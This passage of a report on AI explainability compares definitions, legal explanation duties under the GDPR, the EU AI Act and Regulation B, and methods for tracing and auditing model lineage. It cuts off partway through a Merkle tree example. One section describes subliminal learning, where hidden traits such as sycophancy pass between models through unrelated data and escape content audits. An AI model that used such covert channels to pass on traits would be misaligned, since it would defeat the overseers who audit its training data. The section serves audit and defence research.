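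A user with the lookup table can answer any question about how a change in the four facts would affect the decision, so the table seems ideal by this standard. But Páez also requires a grasp of how the parts depend on one another, which the table does not provide. Someone who had learned three rules could still predict decisions after losing the list, unlike someone who had only looked up rows. The table would also show an engineer which decisions to correct, but not which weights to change. It therefore gives the applicant what she needs but helps the engineer very little, which fits Páez's view that the standard of understanding varies with the task.

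Páez prefers surrogate models, such as short decision trees, to counterfactuals, because a single altered case doesn't show how the features work together. The evidence he cites supports his doubts about counterfactuals better than it supports his preference for surrogate models. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify the factor behind a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactuals alone improved neither ability. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice.

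Judging an explanation by whether it helps users succeed, rather than by whether it is true, also creates a problem. In Rudin's rearrest example, where the surrogate uses race and the original model doesn't, a user of the surrogate could predict most of the scores and still wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Páez could answer that this user has failed at a different task, finding out whether the model discriminates in this way. But the user can succeed at that task only by correctly identifying how the model produces its scores. The single goal of understanding then splits again into predicting what a model does and knowing how it does it.

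### Causes and justifying reasons

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether people need either kind of knowledge. She first argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical feature provides it. The lookup table supports her point, because anyone can follow one lookup but nobody can survey 5 million rows, which makes the table interpretable in one sense but not in another. Once someone specifies which sense they mean, the question has a clear answer. Lipton's separate tests of transparency distinguish these senses, so the vagueness is a reason to define the word more carefully rather than give it up.

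She next distinguishes causes from justifications. A person who asks why a model gave an answer often wants to know what justifies it, but a causal account of how signals passed through the network doesn't translate neatly into reasons. She compares this to asking a person why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons are firing, in a passage that Pedeferri (2021) quotes in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*.

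A lender refuses an applicant and cites her debts, which are high enough that a fair lender could have refused her. But in the lookup table, the row with the same income, debts and missed payments in a neighbouring district ends in approval. Suppose that most people in her own district belong to an ethnic minority, and that the network learned from years of prejudiced decisions to mark such districts down. Her debts could have justified a refusal, but they were not enough to cause this one, and that causal fact undermines the lender's justification.

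Krishnan's comparison works for a report that unit 212 had an activation of 3.1, but not for a report that the network lowered the applicant's score because of where she lives. Although both are causal, the second describes the cause in terms people also use to judge whether a decision is fair. Krishnan is right, though, that a causal account can't justify a decision by itself. If the network had refused the applicant because of her debts, someone would still have to argue that debts of that size are a good reason to refuse a loan.

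Krishnan argues that interpretability is usually a means to other ends, such as justification or non-discrimination. People can often pursue those ends in other ways, and treating interpretability as the problem hides the alternatives. Grote makes a similar argument about medical AI in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity matters insofar as it may stop a model from working reliably on new patients or stop doctors from making good decisions with it.

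The biased refusal supports this argument, because the auditor found the bias by comparing two rows of a table that contains nothing about how the network works. With the whole table, the auditor could also count how often changing the district reverses a decision, and check whether the districts that do worst are those with the most minority residents. For a model with four inputs, looking inside the network would add little.

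Erasmus and colleagues reply that interpretability can still be useful when other solutions exist, and Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the idea. Her argument is weakest when nobody can fill in the table. If the lender switched to a language model that reads whole applications, auditors could test only a tiny share of the possible texts. They would probably think to swap names and addresses, but might not think to test a phrase that is common in one community. In that case, they would have to examine the model itself to find the phrase's influence.

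## How standards and laws use the two words

Standards bodies define both interpretability and explainability, and one American definition nearly reverses the meanings used so far in this report. Laws mostly avoid the two words and describe what a company must tell people. A lender therefore has to work out what each legal duty requires, and whether a convincing but false account would satisfy it.

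### The driver and the mechanic

Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes explanations from interpretations in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An explanation accurately describes the mechanism that led to an output, often so that someone can improve the system. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals, so that the user can decide what to do. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation for a mechanic is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, while the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

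Broniatowski takes the distinction from experimental psychology. When people see a number, they simultaneously form a detailed mental picture of it and a simple "gist" of what it means, and they tend to base decisions on the gist. Someone planning a day at the beach may conclude from a forecast that there is essentially no chance of rain. A meteorologist who can read the forecasting model's equations might recognise an approaching cold front and make other plans.

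In the loan case, the engineer wants what Broniatowski calls an explanation, which is close to what this report has so far called interpretability. An interpretation of the applicant's score would be that this lender considers her too risky. That tells her what the score means, but she asked why she got it, and the answer is a plain-language description of part of the mechanism. Broniatowski's terms are therefore only roughly the reverse of the ones used so far.

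They differ more sharply from Rudin's, because she uses "explanation" for a second model that imitates a black box and may misdescribe it. To Broniatowski, a description that gets the mechanism wrong is a failed explanation.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, keeps Broniatowski's usage. It uses explainability for the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability for what the system's output means given its purpose. A company that follows the framework could therefore call a system interpretable if users understand what its output means, even if nobody understands how it works.

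Even NIST's own reports are inconsistent. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) came out five months after Broniatowski's report, with Broniatowski among the co-authors. It defines an explanation as any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, whether or not it is correct. A separate principle, "explanation accuracy", requires the explanation to reflect how the system really produced its output. The other two principles require that the intended audience can understand the explanation and that the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for. Phillips and colleagues also count information about the data used to develop a system as part of its "process", so their explanations could include some of what the regulator wants to know about lineage.

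### One word for everything

In technical specification TS 6254, from September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and try to avoid it by using "explainability" as the umbrella term (ISO/IEC, 2025). They define a system as explainable if a particular audience can understand why it behaves as it does. The specification is meant to help organisations comply with legal requirements whichever word a law uses.

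Under a draft of the specification, ISO/IEC's *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, a reason can be either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not that information actually affected it. Either one becomes an explanation when it is put into terms that people can understand.

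Krishnan described this gap between causes and justifying reasons. Suppose the lender whose network marks down a largely minority district writes to a refused applicant that her debts were too high. The letter counts as an explanation under the draft because it gives a justification, even though it leaves out her district, which was the deciding factor. This example is also a useful test of the legal duties.

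Some of the draft's other terms are more precise. It separates a "closed box", from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, from an "opaque box", which nobody can read even with full access. These correspond to Rudin's secret and complicated models. The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy", which measures how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is the same as behavioural faithfulness. The draft's list of defined terms has no equivalent for explanatory faithfulness, which concerns the steps behind those decisions.

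AI laboratories use "interpretability" more narrowly, for research into the internal workings of trained networks, such as the work of the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses the word in the same way and calls for investment in interpretability research because developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. NIST, also part of the US government, would classify most of that research as explainability.

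| Source | "Interpretability" | "Explainability" or "explanation" | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | A model is built so that people can read it | A second model imitates a black box | People who make or face high-stakes decisions |
| Broniatowski | What an output means for the user's purpose | An accurate description of the mechanism behind an output | Decision-makers for interpretations, technical staff for explanations |
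| Phillips and colleagues | Not one of the key terms defined | Any evidence or reasoning about an output or process, accurate or not | Whoever receives the explanation |
| ISO/IEC | Comes under explainability | Whatever enables an audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour | Anyone with a stake, from developers to the people affected |
| AI laboratories | Research into a model's internal workings | No fixed meaning | Researchers |

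### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the Austrian phone case, a company's account of a decision was clear but didn't fit the decision. A phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because a profile rated her as not creditworthy. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit assessment firm sent CK a score and stated that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. This information suggested, contrary to the profile, that her credit standing was very good.

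CK complained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed this right. The firm sent nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that CK already had enough information. When she challenged that decision, a Vienna court asked the EU court what the firm had to provide. The EU court answered in February 2025.

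An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the firm give CK the data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The firm would also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

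The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the right exists to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. It concluded that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The firm must enable her to understand which of her personal data it used, however complex the system is. If the firm's two results did differ, it must also explain how it arrived at the one that led to the refusal.

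Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

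The lender's letter about debts would fail this test because it does not mention that the network used the applicant's district, and the reason it gives did not by itself produce the refusal. A counterfactual is harder to judge. The network might well have approved her if her debts had been lower, and a letter saying so would be true but would still leave out the district. The Court's requirement that people can understand which data the company used stops a lender from giving only one convenient counterfactual. The judgment requires the truth about what data went in and what made a difference, but it does not require the explanation's steps to match the model's.

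Even that much is difficult to enforce. CK could see that something was wrong because a very good credit standing doesn't fit with a refusal. An applicant with high debts who reads that her debts were too high has no such clue. The expert's list would have given her a way to check. Under the judgment, an authority or court may have to do the checking instead if the lender claims trade secrets or the evidence includes other people's data.

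### The AI Act after the postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 covers what the provider (usually the developer) must tell the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), and Article 86 covers what the deployer must tell the person affected.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" here is close to NIST's sense. A lender that knows about one in ten people with a score of 600 default can interpret that score without knowing how the network calculates it. Where applicable, the provider's instructions must also cover the system's capacity to supply information relevant to explaining its output. A provider could probably meet this requirement by including a tool such as SHAP, and the article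 sets no test of whether the tool's explanations are faithful.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right also applies when a human makes the final decision based on the system's output. The GDPR's rules cover only decisions made solely by automated means, so a lender could avoid them by having an officer review each score.

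That officer's involvement makes an unfaithful explanation more likely. The officer might see a low score, look through the file for a reason, find high debts and refuse the loan. The officer could then honestly describe debts as a main element of the decision, without knowing that the district lowered the score. To explain the system's role properly, the lender would have to find out what affected the score, and it may have only the provider's instructions to work from. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the explanation to be accurate. The GDPR doesn't expressly require "meaningful information" to be accurate either, but the Court of Justice interpreted the phrase as information about the procedure actually applied. A court could well read "meaningful explanations" in the same way.

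Neither duty has much practical force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 13. They had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A credit applicant who invokes Article 86 today might therefore find that the lender's system does not legally count as high-risk. Systems on the market before December 2027 will stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, and providers may keep selling copies of the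 same model. A lender that buys a scoring system in 2027 and leaves it unchanged may not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Providers also lack detailed guidance on how to comply. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. They have since published one, on quality management, and are still developing the others. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Whether explanations have to be faithful may therefore depend more on the standards than on the wording of Article 13.

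### Principal reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals to applicants for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Broniatowski quotes Regulation B, which implements the Act and requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

This duty is narrower than the European one, since the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted, but its accuracy requirement is more explicit. A lender can't cite income if its model never used income, even if that reason would sound sensible. The letter about debts meets this requirement because the network did use debts. It satisfies the whole duty if debts were also a principal reason, which depends on how the lender ranks the factors.

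The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way to do this. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a simple scoring system gives these points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 12 | 20 | 26 |
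| District | 5 | 15 | 14 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, she falls short by 8 points on debts and 10 on district, so her district is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 14 points on debts and 9 on district, so her debts are the main reason. Both calculations are accurate. A lender that gives several reasons would list both factors here, but in a system with 20 factors, the choice of comparison group could affect whether the notice mentions her district.

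A neural network usually has no separate points to compare, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method. Krishna and colleagues found that such methods can rank the same factors in roughly opposite orders. A notice could therefore list only factors that the network used and still put the wrong ones first. Someone would have to test the network to show that the order was wrong.

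### Purpose or faithfulness

Lawmakers can require that an explanation serve a purpose, such as helping someone contest a decision, or that it be faithful to the model. The GDPR and Article 86 of the EU AI Act lean towards purpose, with words like "meaningful", while Regulation B is more explicit about accuracy.

Purpose-based wording suits the range of people who ask for explanations. Phillips and colleagues compare this to a neuroscientist who explains a finding in technical detail to a colleague and much more simply to friends. The simple version omits details the colleague would need, but it isn't wrong for its audience. A rule requiring every explanation to follow the model's steps would push lenders towards the kind of document the Court of Justice rejected as unintelligible. Faithfulness alone also doesn't make an explanation useful. In the Airbnb experiment, people who saw a model's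 own weights chose no better than people who saw random numbers.

A strict rule could also be impossible to meet. Nobody can give a complete, faithful account of how a large language model computes its answers, so requiring one would effectively ban these models from any decision the rule covers. Some people would welcome that for loans, where Rudin argues that readable models perform as well. But a legislature that wants a ban should probably debate it openly instead of introducing it through the definition of "explanation".

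One argument for requiring faithful explanations is that false reasons can keep people from contesting a decision on the right grounds, even when the explanation seems useful to them. A loan applicant whose rejection letter falsely says her debts were too high may spend two years paying them off, or challenge the lender's figure for them. She won't complain about discrimination, because nothing in the letter suggests it.

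Language models make this problem worse because a lender can use them to write a clear, polite and specific reason for any refusal at almost no cost. If a rule required only that applicants understand the explanation and find it reasonable, the lender could satisfy it without investigating the decision.

The two approaches are closer than they look, because the purposes the Court of Justice identified depend on the reasons given being true. Nobody can effectively contest a decision by arguing against something that didn't cause it. Contesting a refusal mostly requires behavioural faithfulness, meaning a correct account of which facts the system used and which changes would have altered the result. An applicant rarely needs to know the steps between those facts and the result, though a regulator investigating a model that reads whole documents may.

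A law could therefore require lenders to list the data the system used, state which changes would have reversed the decision, and reproduce those results for an authority on request. The authority could then change the applicant's district, run the model again and see the refusal turn into an approval. This would work only if the lender had kept the applicant's data and the version of the model that made the decision, and could prove that it was the same version.

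## What a model's lineage is and what makes it auditable

A lender that has kept the exact version of its model may still not know what went into making it. If the lender built on a downloaded model, other organisations carried out most of the steps and may not have recorded them.

A directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, is a convenient way to represent a model's lineage. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) uses points for datasets, models and other files, and arrows for the steps that turn one into another, such as filtering, training, fine-tuning, distilling and merging. It also gives decisions their own points. Suppose a lender trains ten candidate models and releases the one that does best on a fairness test. With a different test, it might have released another candidate, even with the same data and training.

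Anyone who draws a lineage graph has to decide what to include. Longpre and colleagues count a model as derived from another only if it takes over that model's weights. Adhikesaven and colleagues include everything that affected the training, including the data used to build the tools that filtered or converted documents. They separately record "indirect" dependencies, such as a test that guided the developers' choices without affecting the weights, and leave out work that the developers merely cite.

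### One graph, traced both ways

The choice of definition matters even in a small graph. This one has five models and three collections of documents, D1 to D3:

| Result | Step | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Training | D1 |
| Model C | Training | D2 |
| Answers | C responds to a list of questions | C and the questions |
| Model B | Fine-tuning | A and the answers |
| Model E | Fine-tuning | A and D3 |
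| Model F | Averaging weights | B and E |

Tracing F backwards starts with its parents, B and E. E leads to D3 and A, and A leads to D1. B also leads to A and, through the answers, to C, D2 and the list of questions. F's original sources are therefore all three collections and the list of questions.

Tracing D2 forwards gives a single path, from D2 to C, C's answers, B and then F. But someone who searched the training files of A, B and E for documents from D2 would find none, unless C had repeated a document verbatim. B's file contains only what C wrote, and F has no training file.

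The averaging step preserves some of what B learned from C. For each weight,

*F = (B + E) / 2 = A + ½(B − A) + ½(E − A)*

If a weight is 2.0 in A, 2.4 in B and 1.8 in E, it is 2.1 in F. Half of the change that C's answers made to B remains in F's weights. The effect on F's behaviour could be more or less than half, because a network's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights.

Suppose D2 contains old loan decisions from a bank that marked down a largely minority district. A regulator who wants to know whether those decisions influenced F has to find the path through C. If each model's page lists only the models whose weights it inherited, F's page lists B and E, and both of their pages list A. The regulator never gets to D2. Longpre and colleagues' definition suits their study of which models people build on, but it would also leave out C.

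### Lineage and related terms

Several other words describe parts of this picture or what people can do with it:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The origin of one item | Who collected D3, and from where |
| Traceability | The ability to follow links in either direction | Getting from F back to D2, or from D2 forward to F |
| Reproducibility | The ability to repeat a step and get the same result | Averaging B and E again to get F |
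| Transparency | How much the developer discloses | Whether the public can see any of this |

A developer can be transparent about a lineage that is wrong, or show an accurate one only to an auditor.

Some sources use these terms differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats provenance as the wider term, covering lineage as well as ownership, legal rights and trustworthiness. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) use traceability to mean the ability to link a model's output to its source data. Making that link is much harder than following links between models and datasets, because a model's weights contain no references to the documents it was trained on.

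Reproducibility is also limited. Anyone with the source code and build tools for an ordinary program can, in principle, rebuild it and check that every bit matches. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that training doesn't allow this because the order in which chips carry out calculations varies, which changes how numbers are rounded. These differences build up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. An outsider who has B and E can therefore check exactly how F was made, but can't check A by training it again.

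### True links and missing links

A lineage is auditable if someone other than the developer can establish that every stated link is true and that no link is missing.

To test a stated link, the outsider needs evidence about one step. They can test the link from B and E to F by averaging the weights again. Evidence for the link from C's answers to B might be a signed training record or a statistical test of ancestry like the one in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026).

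Showing that no link is missing is harder because it means ruling out every other model and dataset that could have contributed. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model may appear to have few dependencies because its developers disclosed little. Investigators can't always fill the gaps by examining the finished model, since steps such as filtering documents or converting scanned pages leave little or no trace in the weights.

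Even exact reproducibility would only partly solve this. If an outsider could fine-tune A on the answers and get exactly B's weights, that would fully account for the fine-tuning step. But the result would be the same whoever had written the answers, so the outsider could reproduce B without learning that C exists.

A stated link can also be true but too vague to use. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that a paper may name only a model family, such as "Olmo 3 32B", while the code refers to a specific version. They record each link only as precisely as the evidence allows. Datasets have the same problem, particularly when they consist of web addresses whose contents can change or disappear.

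### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of this kind. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it from a crawl of the public web. It contains links to about 5.8 billion images, with captions, so anyone training a model on it must download the images separately. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators, used parts of it.

In December 2023, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included child sexual abuse material. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The researchers sent links to a Microsoft service that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, without looking at the images themselves, and a Canadian child-protection centre checked the matches.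 They then searched the dataset for similar entries and repeated the process. According to 404 Media, they found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008.

About 30% of the links the researchers checked no longer worked, so models trained earlier may have learned from images that nobody can now examine. Two models can both be accurately described as "trained on LAION-5B" even if they were trained on different images.

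Hendrix quotes the report's recommendation that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 should be "deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible" if they had no safety measures. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the recommendation more broadly, as covering models trained on LAION-5B. Both versions required someone to find the models. The link from the dataset to Stable Diffusion was public, but the later links were scattered. Thiel thought there were probably thousands of models based on version 1.5, because users could easily continue its training on their own images and share the results. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software connected the dataset to all these descendants. Documentation was often missing too, as *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face had no model card.

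Even the best-known descendant, an older version of Stable Diffusion that the Stanford researchers had singled out, stayed online for months. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, describing this as a planned retirement of research models that it no longer maintained. The removal did not affect copies and descendants elsewhere.

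LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the report. LAION (2024) later released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected material, including the 1,008 from Stanford. An ordinary record of the changes would have given readers the addresses of the abuse images. But LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters had flagged as possibly unsafe, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which links were illegal. Other organisations can use the same comparison to clean datasets derived from LAION-5B, but this doesn't change models already trained on the old version.

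Thiel also pointed out that the investigation was possible only because LAION-5B was open. If the dataset had been secret, outsiders could not have found the images or identified the models trained on them.

### Subliminal learning

The abuse images in LAION-5B were at least detectable in the dataset itself. If auditors could inspect every training file and remove anything harmful, they might not need to know where the files came from. In the graph above, for example, they could read all of C's answers before anyone fine-tuned B on them.

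Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this may not be enough. In one experiment, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a student model on them, and the student also came to prefer owls, although the sequences had nothing to do with owls. They called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code.

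The owl preference passed to the student only if the two models shared a base model. This is an important control because, if the numbers had contained a message about owls that any model could decode, a student with a different base should have learned the preference too.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes a small image network in which Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no purpose. The teacher learns to recognise digits. A student with the same random starting weights then learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognises digits well above chance, even though it never sees one during training.

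The reason is that both sets of outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *Δ*. For an input *x*, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J(x)Δ*, where *J(x)* lists how much each output changes per unit of change in each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference, its first step *d* is proportional to the average of *J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ*. To see how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by *Δ*:

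*Δᵀd = average of |J(x)Δ|²*

A square can't be negative, so the step either moves the student towards the teacher or is at right angles to that direction. This holds whatever the inputs are about, but only if the two models start from the same weights. Otherwise, their outputs differ for other reasons too. The argument also doesn't show how much of a trait the student will acquire.

Later work has extended the finding. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a teacher with that skill. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* found that a model can pass on a preference just by scoring the student's answers, so a model that writes none of the training text may still belong in the lineage. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two studies that found the effect brittle, and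 *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it weak when both models were early in training.

### Detecting a hidden trait

Madl investigated whether auditors could predict subliminal learning before training the student, and found that they could in the small image network. Madl measured how closely the student's first step lined up with the change in the teacher's weights. Across 54 types of noise, this measure predicted the student's later accuracy very well (a rank correlation of 0.95). For noise made up of fine detail, it predicted an accuracy of 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected such noise to transmit little.

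The same measure was unreliable in language models. Madl fine-tuned teachers to favour a particular word, such as "seven", and trained students to match the teachers' predictions with that word left out. The students' probability of using the word still rose, from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in a Pythia model and 0.6 in a Qwen model. Related words such as "six" and "eight" had carried the preference. When Madl also left out the 100 most closely related words, the probability in the Pythia model fell from 0.49 to 0.03, while leaving out 100 random words of similar frequency made no difference.

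This kind of preference also passed from a Pythia teacher to RedPajama, a separately trained model with a different base, about as strongly as to another Pythia model. A different base is therefore not proof of safety. The preference was easy to find after training, however. Comparing a student's word probabilities with those of students that had no hidden preference identified affected students almost perfectly.

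Madl found no reliable way to audit a third kind of trait, the habit of agreeing with users' false claims. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency even though Madl had left words such as "yes" and "wrong" out of the training targets. The comparison of word probabilities showed that something was unusual but didn't identify it, and suppressing the flagged words didn't remove the habit. The prompts still contained factual claims, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the owl experiment that a habit can spread through unrelated data.

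These results make a good case that inspecting content can't replace knowing ancestry. A and C were trained separately, so a preference like the one for owls would be less likely to pass from C to B than if C had been fine-tuned from A. An auditor couldn't tell from the answers whether C was trained separately or fine-tuned from A. Knowing the ancestry helps the auditor judge the risk, although Madl's word preferences show that it can't rule the risk out.

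More sophisticated inspection may recover some of the hidden information. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that finds a teacher's trait by searching for prompts that fit the data the teacher produced for the student. It also introduces a method that reads the trait from the changes to the student's weights. This second method needs the base model for comparison, so its user must already know part of the student's lineage.

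### Whether lineage explains behaviour

Lineage can explain why a model has a tendency that its own training file doesn't account for. Studying the neurons of the student model that prefers owls might show how it produces the word "owl", but not that the preference came from numbers generated by another model. Hohensinner and colleagues argue that tracing a bias to its source can also help developers distinguish bias in the data from bias caused by the model's design or training, and correct the data before the next training run.

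But F has the same lineage whether it approves an applicant or refuses one, so lineage can't by itself explain why two applicants got different results. The explanation must involve their applications and what the model did with them. In *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) accordingly separate traceability, which concerns how a system used its data, from explainability. But they try to connect the two by estimating how much individual training examples pushed a model towards a particular prediction, and by storing the estimates so that any later change can be detected. An auditor can then confirm that nobody has altered an estimate, but this doesn't show that the estimate is correct.

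A lineage graph also helps in planning experiments. Suppose the regulator suspects that the old loan decisions in D2 taught F to mark down the minority district. Researchers could remove those decisions, train C again, have it answer the same questions, fine-tune A on the new answers to get a new B, and average the new B with E to get a new F. The graph shows that A and E can stay as they are. Because training varies from run to run, the researchers would need to repeat this several times. If the penalty consistently disappeared, they would have good evidence that the old decisions caused it, although an engineer would still have to study F to find out how it applies the penalty. They could run the experiment only if C's developer had kept D2, the questions and the training settings.

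## Keeping and proving records of how a model was made

C's developer would have to save these things during training because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can reconstruct a lost training record afterwards. Outsiders also need a reason to believe the record. They may have only the developer's word, or they may have a mathematical proof, although full proofs of training have so far covered only small models.

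### From the first document to the released weights

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, recommend logging every event and decision in a model's life in a form that reveals later changes. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, adds software versions and hardware, because both can affect the weights. Their lists together cover roughly these stages:

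| Stage | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Collection | Where and how each document was obtained, and its licence |
| Filtering | The code, its settings and any model that helped to select documents |
| Mixing | The share of each source and the order in which training used the documents |
| Training | Parent models, settings, random seeds, software, hardware and saved checkpoints |
| Synthetic data and feedback | Which people or which version of which model produced it |
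| Release | Test results, exceptions, and who approved what |

Some of these entries take less space than one might expect. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. A random seed (42), fixed rules and the lists of data files determine the order of the tokens, so nobody has to store that order.

The source of synthetic data is harder to record because companies change the models behind their services without changing the names. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public list of changes. Recording that GPT-4 wrote the answers in a dataset therefore doesn't identify which version wrote them.

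Approvals are often recorded in the wrong place. In an example from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which fine-tuned version was running and who approved it, but the evidence is scattered across configuration files, tracking software and emails.

### Statements in a common format

The simplest records are documents written by the developer. A datasheet describes a dataset's contents, collection and known biases, and a model card does the same for a model. Ojewale and colleagues describe these documents as snapshots, often compiled by hand from internal notes, that omit what happened between releases. Readers have to trust the developer that the documents are accurate.

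Many records are also incomplete. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) reports that a 2024 audit found more than 70% of licences missing on popular dataset-hosting sites. The blog post *Fine-Tuning Dataset Provenance* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the same figure for an audit of 44 fine-tuning datasets, probably the same audit, and adds that over half of the licence categories were wrong.

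An AI bill of materials lists a model's components in a form that software can read. The idea comes from ordinary software, where companies use such lists to find every product that contains a faulty component. Cesarano and Monperrus object that the proposed AI versions describe individual models and datasets without connecting them.

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a vocabulary for the connections. It has three basic types: entities (things), activities (what happened to them) and agents (who was responsible). In the graph from the last section, model A, C's answers and model B are entities. The fine-tuning run is an activity that used A and C's answers to generate B, and B's developer is the agent. PROV can easily represent a model with several parents, such as the merger of B and E. But it only gives statements a structure and doesn't ensure that they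 are true.

Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project that Nierbeck and Goodyear presented in November 2026, applies this approach to training data. A dataset record covers the dataset's origin, custody and licence. A second type of record lists the datasets that went into a model, with each one's token count and share and a link to its record. The developer marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. So far the project has tried its dataset records on a public Danish training corpus. Publishing claims in one format at a fixed address lets other people compare and challenge them, but the project does not certify that any record is true.

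### Showing that a record has not changed

A developer could still rewrite an embarrassing record after a complaint, but hash functions make this detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called its fingerprint. With a good function, such as SHA-256, changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

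A Merkle tree combines many fingerprints into one. Suppose a developer keeps four files whose fingerprints have two digits each:

| File | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Documents | 12 |
| Sources and licences | 45 |
| Filtering code | 31 |
| Training settings | 82 |
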